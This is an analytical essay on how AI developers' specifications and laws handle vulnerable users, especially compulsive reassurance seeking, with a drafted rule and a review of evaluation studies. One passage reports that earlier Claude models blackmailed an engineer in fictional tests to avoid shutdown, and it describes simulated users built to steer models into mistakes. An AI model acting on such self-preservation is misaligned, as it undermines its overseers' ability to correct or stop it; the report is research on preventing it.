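In December 2025 OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to promote offline support, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be transparent. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

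OpenAI's rules for teen users require ChatGPT to take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and drugs, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the rules ban first-person romantic roleplay even in fiction. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

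The item on secrecy directly addresses something that went wrong in Rottenberg's case, but principles for teenagers would not have covered her because she was an adult. Although a society may reasonably protect children more than adults, hiding suicidal thoughts is dangerous at any age, and a developer could ask its model to explore the reasons for secrecy with everyone at risk.

### The rewrite of October 2026

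OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

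Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally unchanged, and root rules still come only from the Model Spec. However, controlling the side effects of the model's actions is now a user-level principle instead of a root one. OpenAI also puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains the root level's purpose, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

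The bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions and mania and on undermining human relationships probably remain at root level, because OpenAI describes the update as mainly retiring style guidance, and weakening a rule about suicide would be a much bigger change. But OpenAI also reworded many passages, so the 2025 examples may not match the current wording, though they still show how it has approached these cases.

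According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This could support much context-dependent behaviour. For instance, a therapist's professional norms include declining a tenth request for reassurance from a patient with OCD. But a model might equally conclude that the relevant norm is to answer medical questions accurately, and the value alone doesn't settle which norm applies.

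Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond after more thought. For example, it can mention that the user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

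An assistant could follow this guidance with the woman in a manic episode by writing her resignation letter and suggesting that she wait before sending it. The guidance is harder to apply when the illness affects her ability to reflect, because more thinking may only give her more reasons to resign.

OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed style guidance so that the model can adapt to what people prefer. This is an improvement for most users but a risk for lonely ones, because Kirk and colleagues found that people's early ratings favoured a warmer model than they would want a month later. The update keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users may ask for a one-sided answer, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear.

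KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the main principles of a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how the model should use memories and earlier conversations. The model shouldn't use information merely because it is available, and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, easy to misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a single request into a permanent preference. In one example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

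These principles protect people from some of the stigma that follows a disclosure. If a woman once mentioned her bipolar disorder, for example, the assistant shouldn't include it in a letter to her employer. The principles also make the assistant more cautious about connecting a user's six conversations about the same lump, though they don't forbid it. A model that could see the earlier chats and weighed the benefit properly would have good reason to mention the pattern.

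OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. In its own tests, overall compliance with earlier versions ranged from 72% to 89%, depending on the model.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Its few absolute prohibitions concern matters such as weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, so in most conversations about mental health Claude has to weigh the user's wishes and autonomy against their long-term wellbeing.

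Claude should still refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. OpenAI's levels produce a similar result for a prompt like Rottenberg's, but they do so by ranking two rules instead of attaching a condition to one, as Anthropic does.

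Anthropic explains its preference for judgement with an example about emotional conversations. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in them, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. The worry is reasonable, since distressed people often complain about stock referrals. But relying on judgement also makes it harder for outsiders to say in advance what Claude should do, and therefore harder to show that it did something wrong.

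The constitution asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Claude also shouldn't encourage reliance unless the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who doesn't want to learn to write a piece of code, for example, would endorse relying on Claude for it. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

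The reflection test suits compulsive patterns better than anything in OpenAI's text from 2025. Many of the forum members in Barkhuff's study wanted to stop asking chatbots for reassurance, so they did not endorse the habit on reflection. The constitution also counts enabling unhealthy patterns among what people recognise as corrosive in a relationship, which comes close to what clinicians mean by accommodation. But Claude has to apply the test during a conversation with someone who is frightened and would probably insist that they need an answer. The constitution warns against paternalism and moralising, and leaves Claude to decide when declining to answer would amount to either.

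Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, which contain more specific instructions. In prompts from 2025, Anthropic told Claude to avoid facilitating self-destructive behaviour, such as addiction and unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, even on request. It also told Claude to watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and for problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. These instructions don't automatically apply when another company builds a product on Claude.

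### What the law requires

Laws are harder to change than specifications, which developers can revise whenever they like. The laws that apply to chatbots mostly regulate companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. The law could plausibly cover a general assistant that remembers its users, even though most people use it for work.

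This law requires any company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue.

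From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that a company detects danger well, that its detector raises many false alarms, or that many of its users are in crisis. The count will also leave out anyone the detector missed.

An earlier draft of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

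New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It applies to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Companies must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

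Neither state limits how long an adult can use a chatbot or how often they can ask the same question. The man with the lymph node already knew he wasn't talking to a human. If he had been using a companion covered by New York's law, his second notice of this would have been due at about one in the morning, when he asked his sixth question.

The crisis provisions require a referral, which leading models already gave fairly reliably in Rein and colleagues' tests. This requirement sets a useful minimum for careless companies, but if OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's conversations is right, it would have made little difference in his case.

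China has proposed much more intrusive rules. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, a service would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. Providers could not design services to replace human contact or induce addiction. They would have to assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene in extreme cases. If a user explicitly talked of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The final measures may differ.

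The draft deals with availability and dependence directly, which the American laws hardly do. It would also require companies to monitor users' emotions closely, which would cause false alarms and reduce privacy. Having humans take over conversations, which Holly Wilcox also favoured, would require a great many counsellors, and calling a guardian would give some users a strong reason to avoid the word "suicide".

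### Easy examples and human-like language

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 Model Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't help the model or a reader decide what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when several considerations each support it, so the example can't show how much weight any one of them deserves.

The older example about Iceland has this fault. The user hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths, and wants to leave tomorrow to connect the final dots. Almost anyone would hesitate. But if a user has slept four hours a night for a week, is cheerful, and wants help with a loan application for a sensible-sounding café, the plan may be ruinous or perfectly ordinary. A model can learn from the Iceland example what an obvious case looks like, but not whether poor sleep is enough reason for concern without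 the talk of universal truths.

Easy examples have some use because they show a rule's general intent and give testers cases on which everybody agrees. In the 2025 version, OpenAI noted that the public document might not include every detail of the behaviour it wants, so its internal policies may contain harder examples. Outsiders can't learn from or criticise any such examples.

Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI treated its former sections on loving humanity and being curious as matters of style. The objection has some force for vulnerable users. A friendly tone can be a matter of style, but an assistant's concern for the person affects what it does when no rule fits. OpenAI could answer that the new value of care covers this concern more precisely than the former sections did.

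The Integrity Institute has raised a different concern, that human-like language may encourage attachment. OpenAI's approved replies contain plenty of it, such as telling a suicidal user that the model is "here to listen" and telling the sleepless user that it hears how energised they are. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives the concern some support, but its relationship-seeking models went well beyond an ordinary kind phrase, and its coldest model also did harm. For someone in a crisis, the comfort of "I'm here to listen" may well be worth a small risk of attachment. The argument for dropping such phrases is stronger in everyday conversations with someone who already talks to the assistant for hours.

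### Compulsive patterns

None of the rules described here specifically covers repeated reassurance seeking, checking or confessing, or a gambler who asks for betting tips after saying he wants to stop. Anthropic's prompts mention addiction, and its constitution includes a test of whether a person would endorse something on reflection. OpenAI's principles for teenagers cover disordered eating, but no comparable rule for any age group covers a person who checks their skin for cancer every night.

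Some of OpenAI's general rules from 2025 apply to these patterns, but they tend to favour giving the answer. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision without persisting. This is polite with most users, but with the man and his lump, the model would point out the pattern once, he would say he just needs to be sure, and the model would answer him again.

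A similar difficulty arises from OpenAI's rule that when two instructions from the same person conflict, the model follows the later one. Suppose a patient takes Sheppard Pratt's advice and tells the chatbot in the morning not to reassure her about contamination. At midnight she writes, "Ignore that, just tell me the door handle was safe." Read literally, the rule means that her frightened request overrides the instruction she had carefully chosen for such moments. The gambler's request on Saturday would likewise override his wish on Friday to stop.

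OpenAI asks the model to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the wording, and to push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests. A thoughtful model could take that as a reason to keep to the instruction the user gave that morning. It could equally conclude that she is an adult who has changed her mind, as she is entitled to do. The 2026 version doesn't clearly resolve this, since it asks the model both to consider what users would want after more thought and not to substitute its own judgement for theirs.

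One of OpenAI's 2025 examples is titled "User asks for reassurance". The user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" The example shows that the model shouldn't lecture people about history when they ask a friendly question, which is right for nearly everyone. But some people with OCD have obsessions about morality, and one of them might already have asked the same question many times that day.

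## How could a context-dependent specification be written?

Developers could fill the gap on compulsive patterns by writing rules tied to particular conditions, by stating general values and leaving the model to apply them, or by building a separate mode or model for people at risk. All three approaches can work in obvious cases, but they differ when the signs are ambiguous, as they nearly always are early in a compulsive pattern.

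### Rules, judgement and separate modes

Suppose a user asks at eleven at night whether a headache could mean a brain tumour. The assistant explains that headaches nearly always have other causes and says when to see a doctor. Twenty minutes later, the user asks whether it matters that the pain is behind one eye. This may be a sensible follow-up or the second question in a cycle of reassurance-seeking.

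If a rule tells the assistant to stop going over the evidence after two repeats, this user gets an ordinary answer, because they have come back only once. Anyone can predict this from the rule and complain if the model does something else. But whoever wrote the rule had to choose a number without knowing the user, and two repeats will be too many for some people and too few for others. OpenAI defends explicit rules partly because they make a model's behaviour vary less between similar conversations. It also argues that people couldn't debate where the boundaries should lie if the only rule were "be helpful and safe".

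A model that applies general values might answer the question about the eye in two sentences and ask what brought the worry back, which would suit either kind of user. But the same model might list nine causes of eye pain on another night. Users already encounter this kind of inconsistency. One post in Barkhuff's sample described ChatGPT suddenly refusing to answer any more reassurance questions, while another said that AI had encouraged the writer's compulsions.

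People also disagree about what good judgement looks like here. For *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, Guo, Du and colleagues asked three chatbots 21 questions based on the worries of people with experience of OCD, and one researcher labelled the answers. When a second person labelled ten of them, the two agreed no better than chance on whether an answer reinforced "what if" thinking, and barely better than chance on whether it was balanced. Ten answers is a very small sample, but both people were working from written definitions, and a phrase such as "long-term wellbeing" leaves a model far more room for interpretation.

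With a separate mode, the developer has to decide whether the user with the headache belongs in it. Switching modes changes the whole conversation, so if the decision is wrong, every reply will be wrong until someone corrects the mistake. This would happen often, because most flags for a rare condition are false. However, clinicians can design and test a separate model as a unit. *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a company could give a model for people at risk its own document.

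A mode works much better when the user chooses it. If a patient and her therapist turn on a mode that limits reassurance, the assistant doesn't have to guess whether she needs that limit. For everyone else, the best compromise seems to be a rule with a small first step and a stated reason. The small step limits the damage in ambiguous cases, and the reason helps the model judge cases that the rule's wording doesn't fit.

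### Changing only the harmful part of a trait

A person stuck asking the same question needs fewer answers to it, but may need kindness and practical help as much as ever. A good specification would therefore name the part of a trait that causes harm and leave the rest unchanged.

| Trait | What the assistant keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, where it comes with agreement | A kind tone and interest in how the user feels | It stops endorsing a belief or a one-sided story that it has no good reason to accept |
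| Availability | Replies at any hour, on any other subject | It stops answering the same feared question |
| Compliance | Help with what the user is trying to achieve | It slows down the step that the user can't undo |

The split in availability depends on a distinction clinicians already use. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017). They define support seeking as trying to get encouragement or help in coping with distress, and excessive reassurance seeking as trying to feel more certain of being safe from harm. An assistant can give unlimited support to someone who writes "I can't stand this" at midnight, but a user who writes "but could it still be cancer?" is asking for certainty.

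For compliance, a developer could borrow from OpenAI's guidance on the model's own actions, which favours reversible steps and minimising irreversible ones. The same test could apply to what users do with the model's help. When the woman who has slept three hours a night for a week asks for a business plan and a loan application, the assistant can write the plan at once, since she can throw it away. For the loan, it can go through the monthly repayments with her and suggest that she wait until the next day before it completes the application.

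It is less clear that a model can learn such fine distinctions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues looked for separate patterns inside several open models, using simple facts and sums, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5. They found one pattern for agreeing with correct claims, another for agreeing with claims the model could identify as false, and a third for praising the user. Strengthening or weakening one pattern changed the matching behaviour a great deal and the others hardly at all. The two kinds of agreement were almost indistinguishable in the early stages of processing and separated only later.

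That is encouraging, but questions about a marriage, unlike sums, don't have one right answer, and praise is only a small part of warmth. Adjusting a pattern inside a finished model is also more precise than training, which can still change several traits together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that warmth training raised error rates by 6.8 percentage points on plain questions, but by 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. A developer who wants a model to disagree warmly probably has to train for warmth and disagreement together.

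### An illustrative rule for reassurance seeking

The following rule is only an illustration. It isn't taken from any company's specification, and nobody has tested it.

1. Reason: Repeated answers can calm a fear for a few minutes and strengthen the urge to ask again. The assistant should help the user live with the doubt, keep them company while they do, and stay alert to real danger.
2. Signs: The user has had a full answer and asks essentially the same question again, with no new information that could change it. After one repeat, the assistant answers in a sentence and asks what brought the worry back. After two repeats, or as soon as the user says that the relief never lasts, it changes its behaviour as described below. A late hour, an anxious tone or a diagnosis is not enough by itself.
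3. Changed behaviour: The assistant acknowledges the fear, mentions the repetition without blame, and explains why it won't go over the evidence again. It gives no new odds, promises or lists of things to check. It offers help with the next half hour and makes no diagnosis.
4. What stays the same: The assistant keeps its friendly tone, remains in the conversation and helps with anything else. It gives a normal answer about any new or changed symptom, event or test result, and helps with checks that a clinician has requested. It gives emergency advice however often the user has asked.
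5. Override: The user can switch the rule off, or make it stricter, in the product's settings. Asking again during the episode does not switch it off. A limit that the user set in advance holds until the time they chose. A business that offers treatment may make the rule stricter if the user agrees. Nobody can remove the exceptions for new information and emergencies.
6. Lapse: The rule pauses for new information and lapses once the user has gone 24 hours without asking the question. The assistant keeps no lasting note that the user is anxious. With the user's permission, it may remember the question and its answer for a week, so that opening a new chat doesn't restart the count.

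Suppose a father asks whether the chicken he gave his children was safe. The thermometer read 80°C, and the assistant explains that this is hot enough. He asks again, gets a short answer, and then asks if the assistant is completely sure the children won't get ill.

A compliant reply might be: "You want to keep them safe, and tonight has clearly been hard. You've asked about the chicken three times, and the first two answers didn't reassure you for long, so I don't think a third would help. The doubt may last a while even if you do nothing about it. I'm still here. Shall we plan tomorrow's packed lunches, or would you rather talk about what this evening has been like?"

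A violating reply might be: "Yes, I'm completely sure. At 80°C any salmonella dies almost instantly, so the risk is practically zero. If you want to be extra careful, take their temperatures before bed and watch for cramps over the next three days." This reply expresses more certainty than the assistant has and gives him new evidence to examine and two new things to check, although most parents would prefer it. It may also be unhelpful because, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, reassurance passes some of the responsibility for preventing harm to whoever gives it.

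The rule makes the assistant stay because simply withholding reassurance can go badly. All of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviewees said they typically became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and those with OCD also described anger and feeling abandoned. Most kept asking or found someone else to ask. The researchers suggest helping patients seek support instead of reassurance, but seven of the ten people with health anxiety couldn't think of a time they had sought support for it. A vague offer to listen may therefore mean little to them, so the compliant reply proposes something specific.

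The rule also doesn't restrict the first answer, because good reassurance can last. *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a literature overview, describes an experiment by Petrie and colleagues with patients who had chest pain. Some patients had a discussion before the test about what a normal result would mean, some received a pamphlet, and others got neither. Afterwards, their average reassurance scores were 42.0, 39.2 and 35.8 respectively, and the difference persisted a month later. An assistant should explain things properly in its first answer, including what that answer can't rule out, so that the user has less reason to ask again.

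Some researchers already look for behaviour like this. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked, in one of their simulated conversations about OCD, whether a model kept the cycle of reassurance going or gently limited reassurance and encouraged the user to tolerate uncertainty. Pan and colleagues propose "closure" as a design aim, meaning that the chatbot helps a person stop repeated bodily checks or requests for reassurance. They point out that a chatbot's suggestion to stop is different from a recorded change in checking, and that the worry may still return in later episodes.

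### A frightened user with a new symptom

The hardest case for this rule is a person who has asked for reassurance all evening and then reports something that matters. A good starting point is a simulated user in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a paper on methods for evaluating models. She is an English teacher who found a lump near her collarbone three weeks ago and has booked an appointment. She wants reassurance rather than problem-solving, though she knows reassurance "helps for maybe twelve minutes", and she asks the model to sit with her in the loop.

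The evaluation gave GPT-4.1 a score of 9.0 for holding back advice and GPT-5 a score of 4.5. GPT-4.1's reply was affectionate and suggested that sometimes the best people can do is keep repeating "the kind, true things" to themselves. The drafted rule would apply from her first message, because she has said that the relief doesn't last. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 would be right to keep her company and leave the medical plan alone. But repeating comforting statements could easily become another ritual, so a reply that scores high for holding back advice may still feed the loop.

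Suppose that an hour later she writes that she feels short of breath. Panic often causes breathlessness, and she has been frightened all night, but a lump near the collarbone can occasionally be a sign of chest disease, which can also make breathing difficult. The assistant can't examine her, so it should treat this as a new symptom: "That's different from what you told me earlier, so let's deal with it now." It should ask whether she is struggling to speak, has chest pain, or has swelling in her face or arm. If she has any of these, it should tell her to call an ambulance. Otherwise, it should direct her to a medical phone line that is open tonight. It shouldn't mention how often she has asked about the lump, because she might conclude that she will no longer be taken seriously.

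This exception protects her, but it could also make the rule ineffective. The man with the swollen lymph node reported a sorer lump and then a damp T-shirt, both technically new symptoms. Under this wording, he would have received a full answer each time and kept searching his body for another symptom. A better wording would cover only information that might change the earlier advice. The soreness wouldn't qualify, since his own pressing explained it. The T-shirt probably would, because the assistant had told him to look out for night sweats, though a one-sentence answer would have been enough.

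The rule is meant to make the model predictable, but it still relies on the model to judge what might change the advice, which is where a mistake would be most dangerous. The model should lean towards answering, though it needn't add every possible warning. Suppose that only one in 500 such reports points to something urgent. If the model answers them all, it gives 499 unnecessary answers for each necessary one. Answering them all is still right if missing the urgent case would do more than 499 times as much harm as an unnecessary answer, which may leave the user worrying for another half hour.

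This reasoning works less well for someone who finds a new symptom every night for a year, because seeking unnecessary answers becomes the habit that the rule is meant to interrupt. A clinician could examine this person and agree with them on which changes are worth reporting. The assistant should suggest getting such a plan well before the questions have gone on for 100 nights, and could then work from it.

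An assistant also cannot assume that an anxious person is healthy. In *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004) studied 95 outpatients whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission, and about a third reported substantial health anxiety. These people have good reason to watch for changes, and their doctors may have asked them to. Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish reassurance seeking from monitoring that is part of a care plan. If a user with a history of cancer asks how to do a monthly self-examination, the assistant should explain it each time, even if the user asks every month.

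### Teaching reasons and teaching examples

A well-written specification is of little use if the model learns only part of it. The most relevant training evidence comes from Anthropic, though it concerns a very different problem. Earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training that behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

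Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the large difference came from how it explained itself.

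Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, looked much less like the tests. It worked as well as the best version of the direct training with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour. A crucial step in preparing the examples was having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the reply to fit. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

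If the same holds for reassurance, the reason at the top of the drafted rule may matter more than the number of repeats. Training a model only on conversations about lumps might produce one that handles lumps well but reassures another user every ten minutes that his wife isn't cheating. A model that had learned why repeated answers do harm would be more likely to recognise the same pattern in questions about a marriage, a locked door or a sinful thought.

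Reassuring a worried user at bedtime is very different from blackmail, so these results may not carry over. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and don't fully understand why some of their methods succeed. They also think training directly on the target is sensible for some narrow problems, and repeated reassurance may be one of them. Their overall impression is that teaching principles and demonstrations together works best.

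In a more recent and more pessimistic assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because teaching a model reasons can generalize better than teaching it examples alone and still fail by the fortieth message of a conversation unlike any in its training.

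This evidence gives some support to Anthropic's way of writing. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the company's earlier constitution as a document of explicit principles and guardrails, with less emphasis on judging the situation. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic now explains its reasons because doing so makes good values more likely to develop in training. The experiments support including reasons, but they don't show that a developer should leave out specific rules. They also suggest a weakness in separate models for people at risk. A model trained mostly on obvious crises may handle those well but act like any other assistant when someone asking for recipes mentions not having slept for days. A rule that states its reason, with examples from many different worries, looks safest, though nobody seems to have compared the three forms directly.

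### What users could lose

A widower might write to an assistant about his wife at two in the morning for the tenth night running. It would be cruel for the assistant to tell him that it had noticed the repetition and wouldn't go over this again. The drafted rule shouldn't apply to him, because he isn't asking for certainty about a danger, but a model could easily miss the difference. Developers can also misread ordinary feelings. In 2025, Anthropic's instructions for Claude's memory feature listed "talking to you helps" as a sign of dependency, although most people who write that are probably just grateful.

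The objection is therefore serious. A company that can't see its users' lives would be deciding which of their requests are good for them, and it would sometimes take away help that they value. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 276 Belgian adults who used chatbots for their mental health. About 80% found the conversations helpful, and 11% had had a negative experience. The most common reason for using a chatbot, given by 70%, was that it was always available, so any rule that limits availability affects the feature these people like most.

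These figures have limits. The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots for support, so anyone who had tried one and given up was less likely to take part. Someone in a reassurance loop might also call the answers very helpful. Only 45% of the sample would recommend using chatbots for support to others.

Trials offer stronger evidence of benefit, but they mostly test products designed to support mental health. Bernaerts and colleagues describe the first randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell over four weeks of use. Reviews of mental health chatbots reach mixed conclusions. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. When asked what using it had been like, 58% of participants mentioned an improvement in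 their wellbeing without further prompting, though part of the benefit may have come simply from taking part in something supportive. These trials show that a chatbot can help some distressed people, but not that a general assistant helps them by answering without limit.

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues questioned 202 adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recently struggled with their mental health. Benefits were widespread, but participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI and more cases in which it had facilitated harm. The more severe people's problems were, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. A developer can't simply follow that preference, because wanting to be left alone can be part of the danger, but people may leave a conversation if they expect it to end in an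 alert.

Most of these participants were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. If an assistant says "I won't go over this again", someone who already feels like a burden may take it as proof that even a machine has had enough of them. The assistant needs to explain that it won't repeat its answers because they aren't helping, and then keep talking with the person. Participants in the survey also ranked honesty above warmth, which gives some support to separating warmth from agreement.

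Users have reacted strongly when a company made such decisions for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, so many people objected that the company brought the old model back. It then began sending sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and users resented that too.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. The study didn't involve switching between models, but it gives developers reason to expect that even a better reply will seem worse to someone moved to another model against their will.

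The same research weakens the case for leaving everything to preference, because what users want from an assistant depends partly on having used it. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whether or not they had wanted to at first. Shi and colleagues also drew on a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial that measured loneliness among ChatGPT users. In that study, daily conversations shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal.

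A developer can answer much of the objection by starting with small responses, explaining any change and letting users set their own limits. If the assistant misreads a sad person after one repeated question, that person gets a slightly shorter answer and a question about what brought the worry back. If the assistant explains why it is changing course, the user can correct it by saying, "I'm not checking, I'm grieving." A setting lets people decide while they are calm how they want the assistant to respond when they are upset. Guo and colleagues object to giving AI companies a person's mental health history. The rule avoids this by using only repetition within the conversation, unless the user agrees to more.

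Each of these answers has gaps. A small first step does little for someone already deep in a loop. An explanation can give the user something new to doubt, such as whether the assistant is refusing because it has spotted something terrible. Settings do little for people who don't know they have a disorder, and someone in a manic episode may switch off every protection while feeling better than they have in years. For them, the outcome depends on the developer's default, which some users who only wanted to hear an answer twice will find patronising.

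## How could anyone verify that a model follows it?

Testing can show whether a model follows a rule such as the one on reassurance seeking, and whether it avoids applying the rule to users who don't need it. Studies of real people are needed to find out whether the rule helps anyone, and there are almost none. Published tests cover suicide, psychosis and mania far better than compulsive patterns, and even a model with very good scores could still have thousands of bad conversations a week.

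### From single replies to people's outcomes

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Whether the model makes an obvious mistake, such as giving information about suicide methods | Anything that depends on repetition or on an earlier message |
| Multi-turn tests with simulated users | How the model behaves as a conversation develops | Whether real users write and react like the simulated ones |
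| Replayed real conversations | How a new model continues from something a person really wrote | How that person would have answered the new reply |
| Analysis of live use | How the finished product treats its actual users | People the detector doesn't flag, and what anyone did after closing the app |
| Randomised trials | Whether people end up better or worse off | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

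The case of the man with the swollen lymph node shows why single replies are weak evidence. Each answer he got was accurate, and a grader who read them one at a time would probably pass them all. A tester could instead write the first five questions and answers in advance and grade only the sixth reply. This tests the main part of the rule easily, but the model is continuing answers it didn't write, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed the pattern by the third question.

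Almost no evidence of the kind in the table's last row exists. The four-week trials of chatbot use varied a model's warmth or voice, and nobody seems to have tested a written rule for vulnerable users in such a trial. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review from August 2026 that narrowed 3,137 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots to 119 and catalogued 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often sycophancy occurs or what it does to users.

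### Thirty kinds of simulated user

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) varied the user more systematically than most tests. The researchers paired each of five conditions with each of six aims. The conditions were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (a strong fear of being abandoned). The simulated user wanted to have a belief confirmed, be reassured, depend on the chatbot, play down symptoms, get permission or help for something risky, or have their state admired.

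That made 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each one in three conversations with each of nine models, which gave 810 conversations with a median of eight exchanges. Its instructions were to stay in character while steering the model being tested towards a mistake. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the model had made a mistake, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each whole conversation and scored it from 1 to 10 on 13 measures, including an overall rating of concern and separate ratings for dependence and reassurance loops.

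To check the grading, the researchers asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated with the grader model's at 0.49, while two doctors rating the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The grader was about as reliable as one more doctor, but that isn't a demanding standard when doctors agree so loosely. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors didn't know which condition the user was meant to have. Each rating covered one message and one reply, so the ratings can't show whether the grader recognises a reassurance loop, where the harm comes from repetition.

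In a second, more relevant check, Veith Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, scored a third of the conversations as wholes. These scores agreed fairly well with the grader's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weilnhammer had also helped write the profiles, so an outsider's ratings would have been more convincing.

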